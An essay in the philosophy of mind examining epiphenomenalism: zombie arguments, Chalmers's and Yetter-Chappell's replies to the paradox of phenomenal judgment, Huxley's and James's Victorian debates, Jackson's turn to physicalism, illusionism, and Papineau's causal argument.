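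An epiphenomenalist has to say that the listener did not move the lips. Yudkowsky argued that this implies an "outer Chalmers", a closed physical system that writes books about consciousness, and an "inner Chalmers", who is conscious. The outer one would write the same things if there were no inner one, so it has no good reason for what it writes, yet what it writes happens to be true. Yudkowsky counted three separate assumptions in this view, namely that the extra properties exist, that people talk about them for an unrelated physical reason, and that the talk happens to match the properties. Descartes needed only a soul that makes people talk about souls, and a physicalist needs only a brain process, not yet understood, that is consciousness and also causes the talk. Since each added assumption makes a theory less likely, both theories should be more probable than epiphenomenalism.

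This argument is about probability. Yudkowsky also doubted that a zombie world is logically possible, but several readers pointed out that he had found no contradiction in it. One of them, evidently the epiphenomenalist philosopher Richard Chappell, replied that a law of nature guarantees the match, so it is not luck. The laws might have been different, but so might the physical constants that allow life to exist, and that does not usually trouble people who reject divine design.

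Another reader gave what seems to me, at least as far as the analogy goes, the better of the argument.

The physical constants do call for an explanation, but the usual one would not also explain why our qualia match what we say about them. It holds that there are many universes with different laws, and that observers find themselves only in those where life is possible. Creatures whose qualia bore no relation to what they said about them would still be conscious, so conscious observers could exist without the match. Naegle makes the related objection that inert experiences could give no one evidence that the bridging laws produce this match.

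Chappell also replied that the zombie has no bad reasons, because it does not reason at all. In his view, its words are noises, like birdsong, and mean something only to a conscious reader. He likened the zombie's book to one that monkeys had typed by accident. A third reader objected that someone would have to search through a vast amount of gibberish to find a sensible book by the monkeys, so the searcher would supply the sense, whereas the zombie's book needs no such search.

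Chalmers replied to Yudkowsky in the comments. He accepts that zombies are logically possible, but he does not accept the separate claim that consciousness does nothing. He thinks the zombie argument leaves three options open: epiphenomenalism, interactionism, and the view that experience is the inner nature of matter. Even if Yudkowsky had refuted epiphenomenalism, the other two would remain. Chalmers added that he knew of no watertight argument against epiphenomenalism.

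Yudkowsky responded that neither claim can be true without the other. If consciousness helps to make neurons fire, then a world without it lacks one of the causes of their firing, and its zombies would write philosophy papers for no reason. A world in which neurons fire without a cause would be odd, but it is not contradictory, and Chalmers had claimed only that zombies are logically possible. His claim therefore survives the objection. But the exchange does not help the defender of inert qualia, because Chalmers answers by pointing to views on which qualia are not inert.

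### The experience inside the belief

Chalmers's reply to the paradox itself is more useful to an epiphenomenalist. In 1996 he rejected the fifth step, arguing that having a red experience justifies my belief that I am having one, whatever mechanism formed the belief. The twin has the mechanism without the experience and so lacks that justification. The brain may have no justification for its belief, but on his view a person is more than a brain.

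By 2003 Chalmers considered that discussion "at best suboptimal" and relied mainly on rejecting the third step, that the twin has the same belief. He starts from what Mary learns. In her room she could already think about "the quality that red things usually cause in people". In front of the tomato she can also think about "this quality", whatever it may be. Neither thought captures her discovery. Suppose Jill promises to show Jack her favourite shape and then shows him a circle. Jack can think that her favourite shape is this one, but he can also think that it is a circle, which is more informative. Mary likewise acquires a concept, which Chalmers calls R, of the new quality as the quality it is.

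Inverted Mary is an imagined physical duplicate of Mary who sees green where Mary sees red. When they leave their rooms and look at a tomato, they say the same words. But they form different beliefs about the kind of experience tomatoes cause, even though their brains are alike. The natural explanation is that the experience itself is part of the belief. When Mary attends to the redness, it becomes part of her concept. If the concept contained greenness instead, she would be thinking something else.

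Chalmers argues for this without claiming to have proved it. He finds the alternative hard to conceive, since two people with the same brain states and the same experiences could then differ in what they believed about their current experience. He also argues that experiences are special because we are not aware of them through an appearance. If an object two metres tall looks one metre tall, someone who forms an idea of its height by looking will think of one metre, because they have only the appearance to go on. Mary is directly aware of the redness of her experience, so the redness itself can be part of her thought.

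Yetter-Chappell illustrates the idea with someone who has forgotten a song's title. They might say that they wish they knew the name of the one that goes like this, and then hum a few bars. The humming is part of how they express the wish, not a cause of it, and if they hummed a different tune, they would be asking about a different song. In the same way, a quale can shape a thought without causing it.

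The simplest belief of this kind is "this experience is R", where a single act of attention supplies both the "this" and the R. It cannot be false, because R is taken from the same quality that the belief is about. Chalmers keeps this class of beliefs small. A person who expects a burn and mistakes a cold touch for a hot one goes wrong by applying an older concept, hot, to a new sensation. Even "I am in pain" usually relies on an older concept in this way and can be wrong.

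Zombie Mary has no experience to fill the slot in her belief. When she says "so this is what red is like", the belief she expresses is either false or empty, and either way it differs from Mary's. The third step of the paradox therefore fails, as does the paradox's claim about the mechanism, because Mary's belief is partly made up of an experience and the zombie's is not. This also makes Shoemaker's demand for a causal link between experience and belief much weaker. Chalmers reasons that if a causal link to something can give a person knowledge of it, having the thing inside the belief should do at least as well.

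The philosopher Robert Kirk objects, as Yetter-Chappell reports, that something has to connect a person to their own qualia. Your qualia cannot be part of my thought, and if a patch of redness suddenly appeared in a zombie world, no zombie would thereby become aware of it. Kirk imagines that our brains also produce tiny electrical currents that mirror their activity exactly and have no effect on it. Nobody could notice these currents or think about them, although they would stand in the same causal relation to the brain as inert qualia do. Yetter-Chappell answers that qualia, unlike the currents, are part of the person. This answer requires giving up the idea that a person is simply a brain. If Chalmers's theory needs it, the theory already departs from Campbell's view, which is materialist about everything except feelings.

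### Whether the view is stable

Campbell and Kim wanted to treat thoughts as physical and qualia as nonphysical. Chalmers notes that philosophers often hope for this division, but that his theory rules it out. Mary and Inverted Mary are physically identical but have different beliefs about their experiences, so these beliefs are no more reducible to the workings of the brain than the experiences are.

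This creates a difficulty for the view that thoughts move the body but qualia do not. If Mary's belief is the state that plays a certain causal role in her brain, it moves her mouth, but her zombie twin has the same belief and the paradox remains. If her belief includes the redness, her twin lacks it and the paradox fails, but part of the belief has no effect on her mouth. Distinguishing a physical judgment that makes her speak from a fuller belief that includes the redness doesn't help, because the fuller belief still has an inert felt part.

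Chalmers's theory rejects the claim that qualia cause changes in what people think, because a belief can contain a quale without being caused by it. But Inverted Mary thinks something different from Mary and does all the same things. The view that only qualia are inert was meant to preserve the claim that what people think has physical effects, and it has to limit that claim for beliefs about experience.

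The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises a different argument by David Lewis for a similar result. Suppose tasting Vegemite gives people information they could get in no other way, namely that it tastes like V1 and not like V2. Everything physical they know, including what the taste does to their brains, fits either possibility, as long as a different law connects taste and brain in each case. So whether the taste is V1 or V2 makes no physical difference. Lewis concluded that there is no such information. His argument is meant to apply even to people who think tastes have physical effects, so if it works, they must also explain, as epiphenomenalists must, how what Mary learns could affect what she does.

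The belief that a train leaves at 8.15 contains no experience, so it can be an ordinary brain state that gets someone out of the house. Memories and wishes about experience are harder to explain this way. The concept that contains the redness lasts only as long as the redness does, but Mary keeps a vaguer, lasting concept of it when she goes back to her room. Chalmers thinks this lasting concept still differs from Inverted Mary's, perhaps because each has a faint mental echo of her own original experience. If the original experience caused the echo, then qualia have mental effects, as Jackson suggested. An epiphenomenalist can avoid this conclusion by saying that the brain produced both the experience and the echo.

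Suppose Mary longs to see red again and goes back to the door. On this view, whatever makes her longing about that quality, rather than the one Inverted Mary saw, does not help bring her back. Pain is a bigger problem for the view. Someone with a headache wants the hurt to stop and takes an aspirin. On this view, a brain state plays the role of wanting the hurt to stop and moves the hand, and it would have moved the hand in the same way if nothing had hurt.

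A defender can accept this and still insist that most thoughts are effective, but must be careful about how to answer the paradox. Chalmers mentions a broader reply, that zombies may have no beliefs at all because only conscious beings can think about anything. Chappell's comparison with birdsong relies on the same idea. One of Yudkowsky's readers asked whether a zombie who says that the sun will rise tomorrow is also just making noises. If so, consciousness is what makes a brain state a belief about the sun, and consciousness is inert. A man setting his alarm for sunrise would then move his fingers in the same way even if he had no beliefs at all. To keep thoughts effective, an epiphenomenalist has to allow that the zombie believes the sun will rise, and deny it only beliefs about what the sunrise looks like.

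## The view that the whole conscious mind, including the self, is inert

A dualist who cannot separate thoughts from feelings can accept that thoughts also have no effect on the brain, and so become a general epiphenomenalist. This is the older form of the doctrine, and the Victorians who made it famous reached it through experiments on nerves.

### Frogs and a wounded sergeant

Huxley (1874), in *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History*, started from Descartes's claim that animals are machines that feel nothing. Descartes had argued from reflexes, such as blinking when a friend jabs a hand towards your eyes, even though you know the hand will stop. If the body can do that without the mind's help, a more refined mechanism might do everything a sheep does when it runs from a wolf. Huxley did not believe that animals feel nothing, since they have a less developed version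 of the part of the brain on which human consciousness seems to depend. But he thought recent physiology had made the rest of the argument much stronger.

A person with a severed spinal cord feels nothing below the injury and cannot move their legs at will, yet the legs draw up sharply if someone tickles the soles of the feet. A frog with a severed cord can even wipe off a drop of acetic acid placed on its side below the cut. It uses the foot on that side, and if someone holds that leg still, it eventually reaches across with the other. Huxley inferred from the human case that the frog feels none of this.

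Other frogs had lost only the front part of the brain. Such a frog can live for months, perhaps years, but it sits motionless and will starve rather than feed itself. If it is placed on a hand that slowly turns over, it climbs across the edge one leg at a time, keeping its balance, until it sits on the back of the hand. It seems to be blind, but if something irritates its skin while a book stands between it and the light, it jumps past the book to one side. The German physiologist Friedrich Goltz devised these experiments, and Huxley repeated them with the same results.

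His human example was a French sergeant whose skull had been fractured by a bullet in the Franco-Prussian War. The physician E. Mesnet published the case in 1874. The sergeant was usually a kindly and capable hospital attendant, but every two to four weeks he had an attack lasting fifteen to thirty hours. During these attacks he walked about, ate and smoked as usual, but did not react to pins or electric shocks, and drank vinegar as readily as water. During one attack he was in a garden when someone put his cane in his hand. He felt the bent handle, called out "Henri!", went through the motions of loading a rifle, and lay down behind a tree to take aim. During another he wrote to his general to ask for a medal. After a line or two, Mesnet pulled away the top sheet of paper, and the sergeant continued at the same place on the next. Mesnet kept doing this until the last sheet had only a signature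 on it. The sergeant then read over the blank page, moving his lips, and put in corrections where the words would have been.

Huxley admitted that nobody could prove whether the sergeant was conscious during his attacks, but he thought the frog experiments justified assuming that the man was then a mere machine. A reader may doubt this, because the sergeant looked slightly surprised when the first sheet vanished. He also sang three songs perfectly during an attack. Huxley explained that a song once learnt is stored in the brain like a tune in a wound-up musical box, which needs only a touch to start it. That explanation may well be right, but the sergeant had presumably learnt to sing and write while conscious, so the case cannot show that consciousness had no effect on his learning.

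The frog experiments leave a similar gap, because the operation removes brain tissue and, presumably, consciousness together. Huxley wrote that a frog goes through its gymnastics just as well without consciousness. That is true of hopping and swimming, but the frog stops feeding itself, and the experiment does not show whether this is because it lacks the tissue or because it lacks consciousness. James added in *The Principles of Psychology* that arguments from continuity work in both directions. Huxley argued that since an unconscious spinal cord can act intelligently, the brain might do the same by mechanism alone. Others had started from the brain, which they took to be intelligent because it is conscious, and inferred that the spinal cord has some dim consciousness too.

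### The will as a symbol

Huxley saw no evidence that an animal's consciousness ever altered the workings of its body, and he thought the same was true of people. When someone decides to stand up, he held, the feeling of deciding is the "symbol" of the brain state that makes them stand. He also regarded sensations as symbols of the nerve activity behind them, which they resemble no more than a word resembles what it names. He still called people free, in the sense that a greyhound off the leash is free to chase a hare.

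Besides the steam whistle, Huxley used the example of a clock. If there is a soul, it stands to the body as the bell stands to the clockwork, and consciousness is the sound the bell makes when the clock strikes. Neither comparison is exact, because a whistle uses up steam and a bell uses up some of the energy that drives the clock, so each has a small effect on the machine. Most physical by-products have some effect on whatever produces them, which may be one reason it is hard to picture something that has none. James's example of a shadow, which accompanies a walker without influencing their steps, is closer to Huxley's view.

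The plainest statement about the self in Huxley's essay is a quotation from the eighteenth-century Genevan naturalist Charles Bonnet. Bonnet supposed that the body might compare ideas, reason and carry out plans by itself. He wrote that adding a soul that watches this automaton's movements and believes itself to be their author would make a man. Bonnet offered this only as a hypothesis, and perhaps too bold a one. If it is true, the self causes none of the body's movements and is mistaken in believing that it does.

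### Hamlet without Shakespeare's thoughts

James credited the English philosopher Shadworth Hodgson with the decisive step. Hodgson wrote in 1870 that feelings, however intense, cause nothing. He compared events in the nervous system to the stones of a mosaic, which hold one another in place, and feelings to the colours of the stones, which play no part in holding them.

The mathematician W. K. Clifford thought it absurd to say that a man's will connects the message from his chilled skin to the message that makes his legs run. He compared this explanation to a train in which iron couplings hold each half together, but only the friendly feelings between the stoker and the guard connect the two halves. His position differed slightly from Huxley's, because he described physical and mental facts as running side by side, with neither affecting the other, whereas Huxley thought that the brain produces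 feelings.

James rejected the theory but complained that many of its opponents had never really imagined it. He asked readers to apply it to Shakespeare. On this theory, if we knew everything about Shakespeare's nervous system and surroundings, we could show why his hand made the black marks we call the manuscript of *Hamlet*, and explain every erasure, without acknowledging that he had thoughts. We could also write the life of Martin Luther as the history of two hundred pounds of warm albuminous matter. Someone else could write a complete history of what each man thought and felt, and every point in it would correspond to a point in the history of his body without affecting it. If Shakespeare struck out a line he thought feeble, his brain produced both the dissatisfaction and the stroke of the pen, and the dissatisfaction did not guide the pen.

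James suggested that the theory appeals to people partly because nobody can imagine how an idea would move a molecule. He quoted a writer who challenged readers to picture the idea of a beefsteak binding two molecules together. James replied that since David Hume, who argued that we never perceive any tie between a cause and its effect, it has been just as hard to imagine anything binding them together. People who find mental causation unintelligible should therefore not treat physical causation as obvious. This is a good answer to the complaint about imagination, but it doesn't refute causal closure, the claim that physical effects have sufficient physical causes. Those causes could be sufficient even if nobody understood how any cause works. James's better-known objection appeals to evolution.

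### Causing nothing, or causing only other thoughts

James pointed out a further consequence, which he believed only Hodgson had stated openly. If feelings do not cause nerve events, they cannot cause each other either. When someone hears good news and is glad, the nerve event that accompanies the hearing causes a second nerve event, which accompanies the gladness. The gladness comes after the awareness of the news but does not result from it. Likewise, being aware of the premises does not produce belief in the conclusion, and the two are, as James put it, "simply juxtaposed".

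Kirk, in *Zapping the Zombies*, reaches the same result by a short argument. If the brain causes every quale, it causes the smell of eucalyptus, so no other quale can contribute to that smell. But this doesn't follow, as Sepetyi (2021) points out in *Robert Kirk's Attempted Intellectual Filicide*. A brain event could cause a pain that then causes distress, in which case the brain would cause the distress through the pain. Or the brain event and the pain could cause the distress together, with neither being enough alone.

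General epiphenomenalism has a strict version, on which mental events cause nothing, and a looser one, on which they cause other mental events but nothing physical. Causal closure is a principle about physical events, so it is compatible with both.

The looser version has the odd consequence that the state of a person's brain at noon may not settle what they are experiencing at noon, although it does on the usual one-way picture. If a pain at one minute to noon helps to produce distress at noon, two people whose brains were exactly alike at noon might differ in how distressed they were, because of what they had felt a minute earlier. Nobody could discover the difference by asking them, since their brains would make them give the same answers.

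Nagasawa uses the looser version to defend Jackson. Michael Watkins, Stjernberg and Neil Campbell had each argued that if qualia are inert, Mary cannot learn anything from them, so Jackson's epiphenomenalism undermines his own argument against physicalism. Nagasawa replies that closure obliges dualists to deny only that qualia have physical effects. Mary's experience and her knowledge both belong to the mental domain, so one can cause the other. When she leaves her room:

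1. Light from the tomato puts her brain into a new state.
2. That state causes the redness of her experience.
3. The redness causes her to know what red is like.
4. The same brain state leads, through other brain states, to her exclamation.

Neither the redness nor the knowledge causes Mary's exclamation. Nagasawa agrees that denying that her qualia make her exclaim is implausible, but he regards this as a difficulty for epiphenomenalism in general, not a sign that Jackson contradicted himself. That seems fair as a point of logic.

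### Yetter-Chappell's non-physical self

Yetter-Chappell defends the strict version. In "Dualism all the way down", she argues that the paradox of phenomenal judgment is persuasive only on the unstated assumption that the person is a physical thing and their beliefs are physical states. Qualia that have no effect on the physical world would then have no effect on the person. She thinks a dualist should reject this assumption, because if qualia are non-physical, the self and its thoughts must be at least partly non-physical too.

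In the version of her theory she mostly uses, the self consists entirely of conscious experience. The brain generates the self but is not part of it. She accepts that other dualists may prefer to count the brain as part of the self, and thinks her solution would still work, because a person would know about their experiences through the conscious part.

Suppose a mosquito has bitten someone. Their brain generates an itch, and they notice it, believe that a mosquito caused it and want it to stop. On Yetter-Chappell's theory, the noticing contains the itch, and the self contains both, along with the belief and the desire. Because the itch is already part of the person, nothing needs to carry information from the itch to the person.

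Chalmers holds that beliefs about one's own experience contain the experience, so a zombie cannot share them. Yetter-Chappell extends this to every belief. She argues that a belief has to represent the world to someone, and that it does so through conscious experience. A zombie therefore has no beliefs, even about the weather, though it has the brain activity that would underlie them. She also thinks that a "ghost twin", an imagined mind just like hers with no brain or body, would share all her beliefs. On this view, a person and their zombie twin also don't share a mechanism for forming beliefs, because the bridging laws help to form the person's beliefs and the zombie's world has no such laws.

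This view is more consistent than the attempt to keep thoughts physical and make only feelings non-physical. But it fits a person's current thoughts better than their other beliefs. A woman absorbed in a football match still believes that Rome is in Italy, though nothing about Rome is in her consciousness. If every belief is essentially conscious, it is hard to say where this one is. Yetter-Chappell could answer that the woman's brain is merely disposed to produce the belief, but then people in dreamless sleep would believe nothing.

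### Kirk's currents

Sepetyi recounts that Kirk introduced zombies in 1974 as part of an argument against physicalism, but later changed sides and tried to show that zombies make no sense. Kirk objected to the idea that a human being consists of a working body and some inert qualia. In his view, people who think about, attend to or compare their experiences must store and retrieve information, which involves some changes causing others. Inert qualia cannot do this, so the body must. But then it is hard to see how anything the body does could be about qualia that never affect it.

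Kirk first made the point by imagining that his zombie twin, Zob, lives in a world where an odd law of nature makes Zob's visual processing cause moving pictures on the soles of his feet. The pictures match the processing in every detail, but Zob never looks at his soles and so knows nothing about them. If the same processing produced inert qualia instead, they would match it just as well and affect it just as little. If anything, they would be less accessible, because Zob could at least look at his feet. Kirk could find no reason why the qualia should make anyone aware of them when the pictures would not. He thought that being non-physical does not help, since it has no obvious link to being conscious.

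The electrical currents that Kirk imagined in 2008, which mirror brain activity unnoticed, play the same part as the pictures. As Yetter-Chappell sets out the argument, Kirk considers three things that might put people in touch with their qualia but not with the currents:

- **The brain.** But the same brain processes produce both.
- **The nature of qualia.** But whatever inert things are like in themselves, they cannot make anyone notice them.
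- **The relation between brain and qualia.** But it is a mystery what relation this could be that the brain could not also have to the currents.

Kirk concluded in *The inconceivability of zombies* (2008) that this whole conception of consciousness contradicts itself.

Yetter-Chappell replies that Kirk left out the relation between qualia and the self. A pain has to be someone's pain, because experiences are by nature things that someone experiences, whereas an electrical current can exist with nobody there. Qualia, unlike currents, are therefore suited to make up a self. She argues that treating a mind and its currents as parts of one larger thing would not restore the parallel, because that thing would be no more aware of its currents than a mind taken together with the Eiffel Tower would be aware of the Eiffel Tower. She also rejects Kirk's question of how a zombie would become aware of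 qualia if the laws of its world changed and it acquired some. On her view, there was nobody there before the change to become aware of anything, and the self would come into existence along with the qualia.

Sepetyi also says that Kirk assumes thinking is physical, and suggests that awareness of a pain might be inherent in the pain. The two might occur together without the pain causing the awareness, just as a polygon's sides and angles occur together without the sides causing the angles.

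These replies seem to me to succeed for an experience someone is having now, but they work less well for the activities Kirk had in mind. One of his examples is preferring one wine's taste to another's. Usually the first taste is over before the second begins, and any awareness built into the first taste ended with it. Sepetyi accepts that awareness of a past experience requires a causal link to that experience, and the strict version rules out such a link.

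On Yetter-Chappell's account, the brain links a taste to the later memory of it. Whatever produced the first taste leaves a trace in the brain, and the trace later produces a similar experience, which becomes part of the act of remembering. The first taste itself contributes nothing. The philosopher Anthony Rudd objected that such theories preserve only the appearance of memory. She replies that epiphenomenalists can still distinguish real memories from false ones, since a false memory of being Napoleon doesn't come from such a trace, and that her account only has to satisfy epiphenomenalists. Her reply answers a charge of incoherence, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks that remembering a taste means being affected by it.

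### How separate experiences form one mind

If a self consists of experiences, why do some belong to one self and not another? Yetter-Chappell compares this to asking what puts a tree on one farmer's land and not a neighbour's. Someone who thinks of space as a kind of container will say that the tree occupies a certain region of it, while someone who thinks of space as relations between things will say that the tree is near the other things on the farm. Similarly, a mind might be a container, such as a soul, that holds experiences. Or, as Galen Strawson has argued, the self might be nothing beyond the experiences, in which case a feeling is mine because it occurs together with my other experiences in a single consciousness.

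Rudd doubted that an epiphenomenalist could explain this togetherness. When someone sees and hears a cardinal, different brain processes deal with the redness, the bird shape and the song. If each process produced its own experience, and the experiences had no effect on one another, nothing would seem to join them into the experience of a single bird. Yetter-Chappell considers whether these three experiences might form a unified experience just by existing. She rejects this because it seems possible for the same three to occur without being unified. She prefers to say that the bridging laws apply to the activity of the brain as a whole, rather than to each region separately, and produce one experience of a singing red bird, so there are no separate pieces to join.

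She presents this as a possibility and says that a thorough defence of epiphenomenalism would have to develop it. A difficulty is that the brain also regulates breathing, keeps the body upright and does much else that nobody experiences, and bridging laws that apply to all its activity together would somehow have to exclude these functions.

The proposal explains unity at a moment, but a person also lasts over time. If the self is only a collection of experiences, and no experience affects a later one, then only the brain connects this morning's self to last night's. The self would stop existing in dreamless sleep, and in the morning the brain would make another that remembered being the first. An epiphenomenalist who believes in souls can avoid this, but must then accept a nonphysical substance that is as inert as conscious experiences.

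### What the self still does

On Yetter-Chappell's theory, the self feels, notices, believes and wants, and a zombie does none of these things. It is less clear whether the self thinks. *There is No Paradox of Phenomenal Judgment* (Yetter-Chappell 2016), a handout that gives an earlier version of the theory, describes cognitive processes as at least partly made up of experience. But one stage of a process normally leads to the next, and on the strict version of the theory only the brain's stages do that. The self may grasp the premises of an argument and then its conclusion, but grasping the premises does not influence whether it grasps the conclusion.

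Yetter-Chappell accepts that the feeling of pleasure does not cause anyone to believe that pleasure feels good. In her example, under different bridging laws, the brain state that now accompanies that belief would instead accompany the belief that pain is good. The pain would feel as bad as ever, but the person would go on thinking it was good, because the physical structure of the brain would keep producing that thought. She accepts that this could have happened but sees no reason to fear that it has, since when she judges pain to be bad, its badness is present in her mind. Even then, the badness does not cause her judgment. If the self could not correct such an obvious mistake under those laws, it is hard to credit it with getting the answer right under ours.

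On this view, neither the self nor its conscious thoughts ever cause speech, even about ordinary things. When someone says that the tea is ready, the conscious thought that it is ready does not cause the words. The philosopher John Foster objected that if what speakers privately mean by their words has no effect on how they use them, it can have no bearing on what the words mean in public. Yetter-Chappell replies that communication needs only a reliable match between the speaker's thought and the hearer's. The speaker's brain produces both the thought and the sounds, the sounds affect the hearer's brain, and the hearer's brain produces the same thought. By convention, the sounds could mean whatever the thought from the same brain state means. This explains how the hearer comes to think about tea, although the speaker's thought still does not cause the words.

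Kirk quotes G. F. Stout's 1931 claim that if epiphenomenalism were true, human bodies would still have built bridges, spoken in Parliament and argued about materialism even if the universe had never contained any experience. On Yetter-Chappell's theory, if the self consists only of experience, her self did not write "Dualism all the way down". Her brain selected the words and her fingers typed them, while she had matching thoughts. She thanks Kirk for his comments on earlier drafts. On her theory, those comments passed from his brain to hers and may have changed what her fingers typed, but his thoughts about her argument had no effect on it.

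She can claim the paper if she counts her brain as part of herself, and she says the convention about meaning best fits this version of the self. A person can fairly take credit for what a part of them does, as a goalkeeper does for a save made with one hand. But then her brain, which produced the paper, has by itself no beliefs about epiphenomenalism or anything else, and her conscious mind, which believes the conclusion, did nothing to get it written.

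Some critics complain that epiphenomenalism takes away our sense that our actions are our own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the brain is in one state when people move their own bodies and in another when something else moves them, and these states can produce different feelings. The feeling of writing a sentence oneself would then be a good sign of whose brain produced the sentence. But the writer, like Bonnet's soul, would be wrong to believe that the thought had moved the pen.

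## The view that qualia do act on the brain

Anyone who believes that a writer's thoughts sometimes move the pen can reject the claim that qualia have no physical effects. Physicalists reject it because they think qualia are physical. Interactionists think qualia are non-physical but still affect the brain. Russellian monists, named after the philosopher Bertrand Russell, think that experience, or something it consists of, is the inner nature of matter and so takes part in whatever matter does. Jackson, who had been one of the most influential critics of physicalism, eventually became a physicalist.

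### Why Jackson changed his mind

In their 1996 textbook *Philosophy of Mind and Cognition*, Jackson and David Braddon-Mitchell argued that there must be a reply to the knowledge argument even if nobody had found it yet. Chan reports the reasoning from the book's 2007 edition in *Can the Russellian monist escape the epiphenomenalist's paradox?*. Epiphenomenalists believe in non-physical qualia partly because they are convinced that Mary learns something. But if epiphenomenalism is true, purely physical events cause that conviction. They would have it even if nothing non-physical existed, so it should not lead them to believe in anything non-physical. They can therefore conclude that the argument about Mary contains a mistake before they have found it.

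In a blog post, the philosopher Edward Feser (2010) quotes Daniel Stoljar and Nagasawa's summary of Jackson's later attitude, which was that the knowledge argument contained "no obvious fallacy" and yet its conclusion had to be mistaken. Feser could see no good reason for this. But it is not unusual to reject an argument's conclusion before finding the error. Zeno argued that Achilles could never catch a tortoise with a head start, and people were right to reject his conclusion long before mathematicians could explain the error. Whether Jackson's attitude is justified depends on whether the case for physicalism is anywhere near as good as the case that fast runners overtake slow ones.

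Jackson gave a fuller argument in the 1998 *Postscript on Qualia*:

1. People know what it is like to see red because seeing red has left a trace in their memory.
2. Nobody should hold opinions that go beyond what the best theory of those opinions' causes requires.
3. Mary's change from not knowing what red is like to knowing it has a purely physical explanation.
4. So what she learns does not go beyond the physical.

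He supported the third step only with a remark in brackets that interactionism is false, which won't satisfy interactionists. Epiphenomenalists accept the third step in the sense that they think physical events cause everything mental, but they need not accept the conclusion. If Mary's knowledge is non-physical, then the best theory of where it came from includes a law linking the physical to the non-physical, as well as facts about her brain. Dualists and physicalists disagree precisely about whether the best theory includes such laws. William Robinson (2002), in *Jackson's apostasy*, likewise found the argument "subtly question-begging".

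Jackson also remarked that it had always been a mistake to say that only people who have seen red can know what seeing red is like, since a false memory trace would be enough. Robinson thought this made no important difference to the knowledge argument. That seems right, because Mary has no such trace, true or false, while she is in her room, and her physics lectures do not give her one.

### What Mary gains

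Jackson still had to explain how anyone could work out the redness of red from physical facts, and he did so by comparing qualia with motion. If motion is only being in different places at different times, someone who knows where an arrow is at every moment can work out everything about its motion. In another possible world, moving things might have a further property that explains why they change place. "Motion" would then refer to that property, which a complete list of positions would leave out. Jackson came to think that qualia are similar, and that in our world Mary could deduce what red is like, although in some other possible worlds she could not.

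He argued that it seems so obvious that she couldn't because colour experience is an unusually quick way of finding out complicated things. A passenger landing in Chicago has to compare the weather with a good deal of other information to tell whether it is typical for the time of year. Colour experience takes no such effort, although what it detects may be just as complicated. If colour vision evolved to help animals find food, it detects complex optical patterns that edible things share and the surrounding forest lacks. A single look usually tells us about simple features of an object, such as roundness. So redness seems to us a simple feature too, and since physics describes no simple feature of that kind, we take it to be non-physical.

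In *Mind and Illusion*, Jackson went on to deny that the experience of red has a quality of redness. On his account, a visual experience represents things as being a certain way. When you look at a tomato, your experience represents something round and red in front of you, but the experience itself is neither round nor red. Jackson, who in 1982 had worried about sounding like a believer in fairies, now compared the supposedly non-physical redness to fairies. A physicalist can accept that some people are in states that represent fairies without accepting that fairies exist, and can likewise accept that experiences represent this redness without accepting that it exists.

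Part of the case for this comes from introspection. If you try to attend to your experience of the tomato, you seem to find only the tomato's apparent colour and shape. If the experience becomes a little brighter, something will seem a little brighter to you. Jackson inferred that how an experience feels cannot change unless what it represents also changes. He acknowledged that bodily sensations are a harder case, since how much someone dislikes a pain is arguably part of how it feels.

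But a person can also believe, with their eyes shut, that there is a red ball on the table, and this belief feels nothing like seeing the ball. Jackson thought that five features of sensory representation explain the difference:

- It is rich, covering colour, shape, place and movement together.
- These parts cannot be separated. A sentence can mention a ball's shape and leave out its colour, but nobody can see the shape without seeing some colour, if only grey.
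- It is immediate, unlike learning about the ball from marks on a page.
- It represents things as acting on us, as when a sound seems to come from behind and to the left.
- It has a distinctive role in changing what people believe.

Once a state has all of these, Jackson wrote, "we get the phenomenology for free". He suggested trying to picture a goal you have only read about. You have to give the scorer a size, the shirt a colour and the goal a place on the pitch. The more of this you manage at once, the more the thought resembles seeing.

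When Mary leaves her room, she enters a state of this kind for the first time and gains the abilities to recognise, remember and imagine it. This is close to the ability reply that Lewis and Nemirow gave years earlier. Because the state is in her brain, it is easy to explain how it could lead her to exclaim or to have her bedroom painted red.

A dualist will object to the words "for free" and say that Mary's zombie twin would have a brain state with all five features but no experience. Jackson replied that the physical facts rule out such a twin. He argued by analogy with the temperature of a gas. Scientists found that the motion of molecules does everything temperature was supposed to do. Our concept of temperature is the concept of whatever does those things. Otherwise, scientists should have concluded that gases have no temperature. Jackson thought the physical facts must similarly determine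 what experiences people have, and that someone could in principle work out those experiences from the facts.

Many physicalists think Jackson set the standard too high. They hold that an experience of red can be a brain state even if nobody could ever deduce what it is like from a description of the brain. Jackson replied that if nobody could deduce it, nobody would have a reason to believe in it. A physicalist who thinks all our evidence comes from the physical world might as well believe in a bare physical world, in which nothing is true except what follows from the physics. This is a serious problem for anyone who believes in experience only because it explains behaviour, but most people think that having experiences gives them another reason to believe in it.

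### Whether there are any qualia

Illusionists such as Dennett and Keith Frankish take Jackson's later view further. They hold that there are no qualia, and that the brain represents its own states as having them. Strictly speaking, illusionists do not reject the claim that qualia have no physical effects, since things that do not exist have no effects. But the belief in qualia is a brain state, and it has the effects that redness was supposed to have. Mary says "so this is what red is like" because her visual system has entered a new state and her brain misrepresents that state.

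An epiphenomenalist can't easily call this illusionist explanation incomplete, because both views hold that people's talk about qualia can be fully explained without qualia. They disagree about whether qualia exist at all, which the illusionist denies.

The usual objection to illusionism is that an illusion is itself an experience. When a driver sees a mirage, the road is dry but still looks wet. If someone's tooth seems to hurt, surely it hurts. The illusionist replies that "seems" means only that the brain represents something as true. On this view, a toothache is a state that takes over a person's attention and makes them groan and ring the dentist, and they are wrong only in thinking that it also has an indescribable inner quality. The reply is consistent, but anyone with a bad toothache is likely to be surer of that quality than of any premise used to argue against it.

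### Papineau's causal argument

Most physicalists accept that there are experiences and identify them with something in the brain. The standard argument for doing so is causal, and David Papineau stated it in his book *Thinking about Consciousness* (2002). In the short version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russellian Monism* quotes, it has three premises:

1. Conscious events have physical effects. Thirst, for instance, sends people to the kitchen.
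2. These effects have full physical causes.
3. They do not happen twice over, once from a conscious cause and once from a separate physical one.
4. So the conscious causes are identical with some part of the physical causes.

Papineau's argument shares most of its premises with the argument for epiphenomenalism. Both assume causal closure and deny that people's actions always have two sufficient causes. Epiphenomenalists also assume that pain is not physical and conclude that it does nothing, whereas Papineau assumes that pain does something and concludes that it is physical. Choosing between them therefore depends on whether it is more certain that pain has effects or that it is not physical. Before hearing of the Mary thought experiment, most people would say it is more certain that pain has effects.

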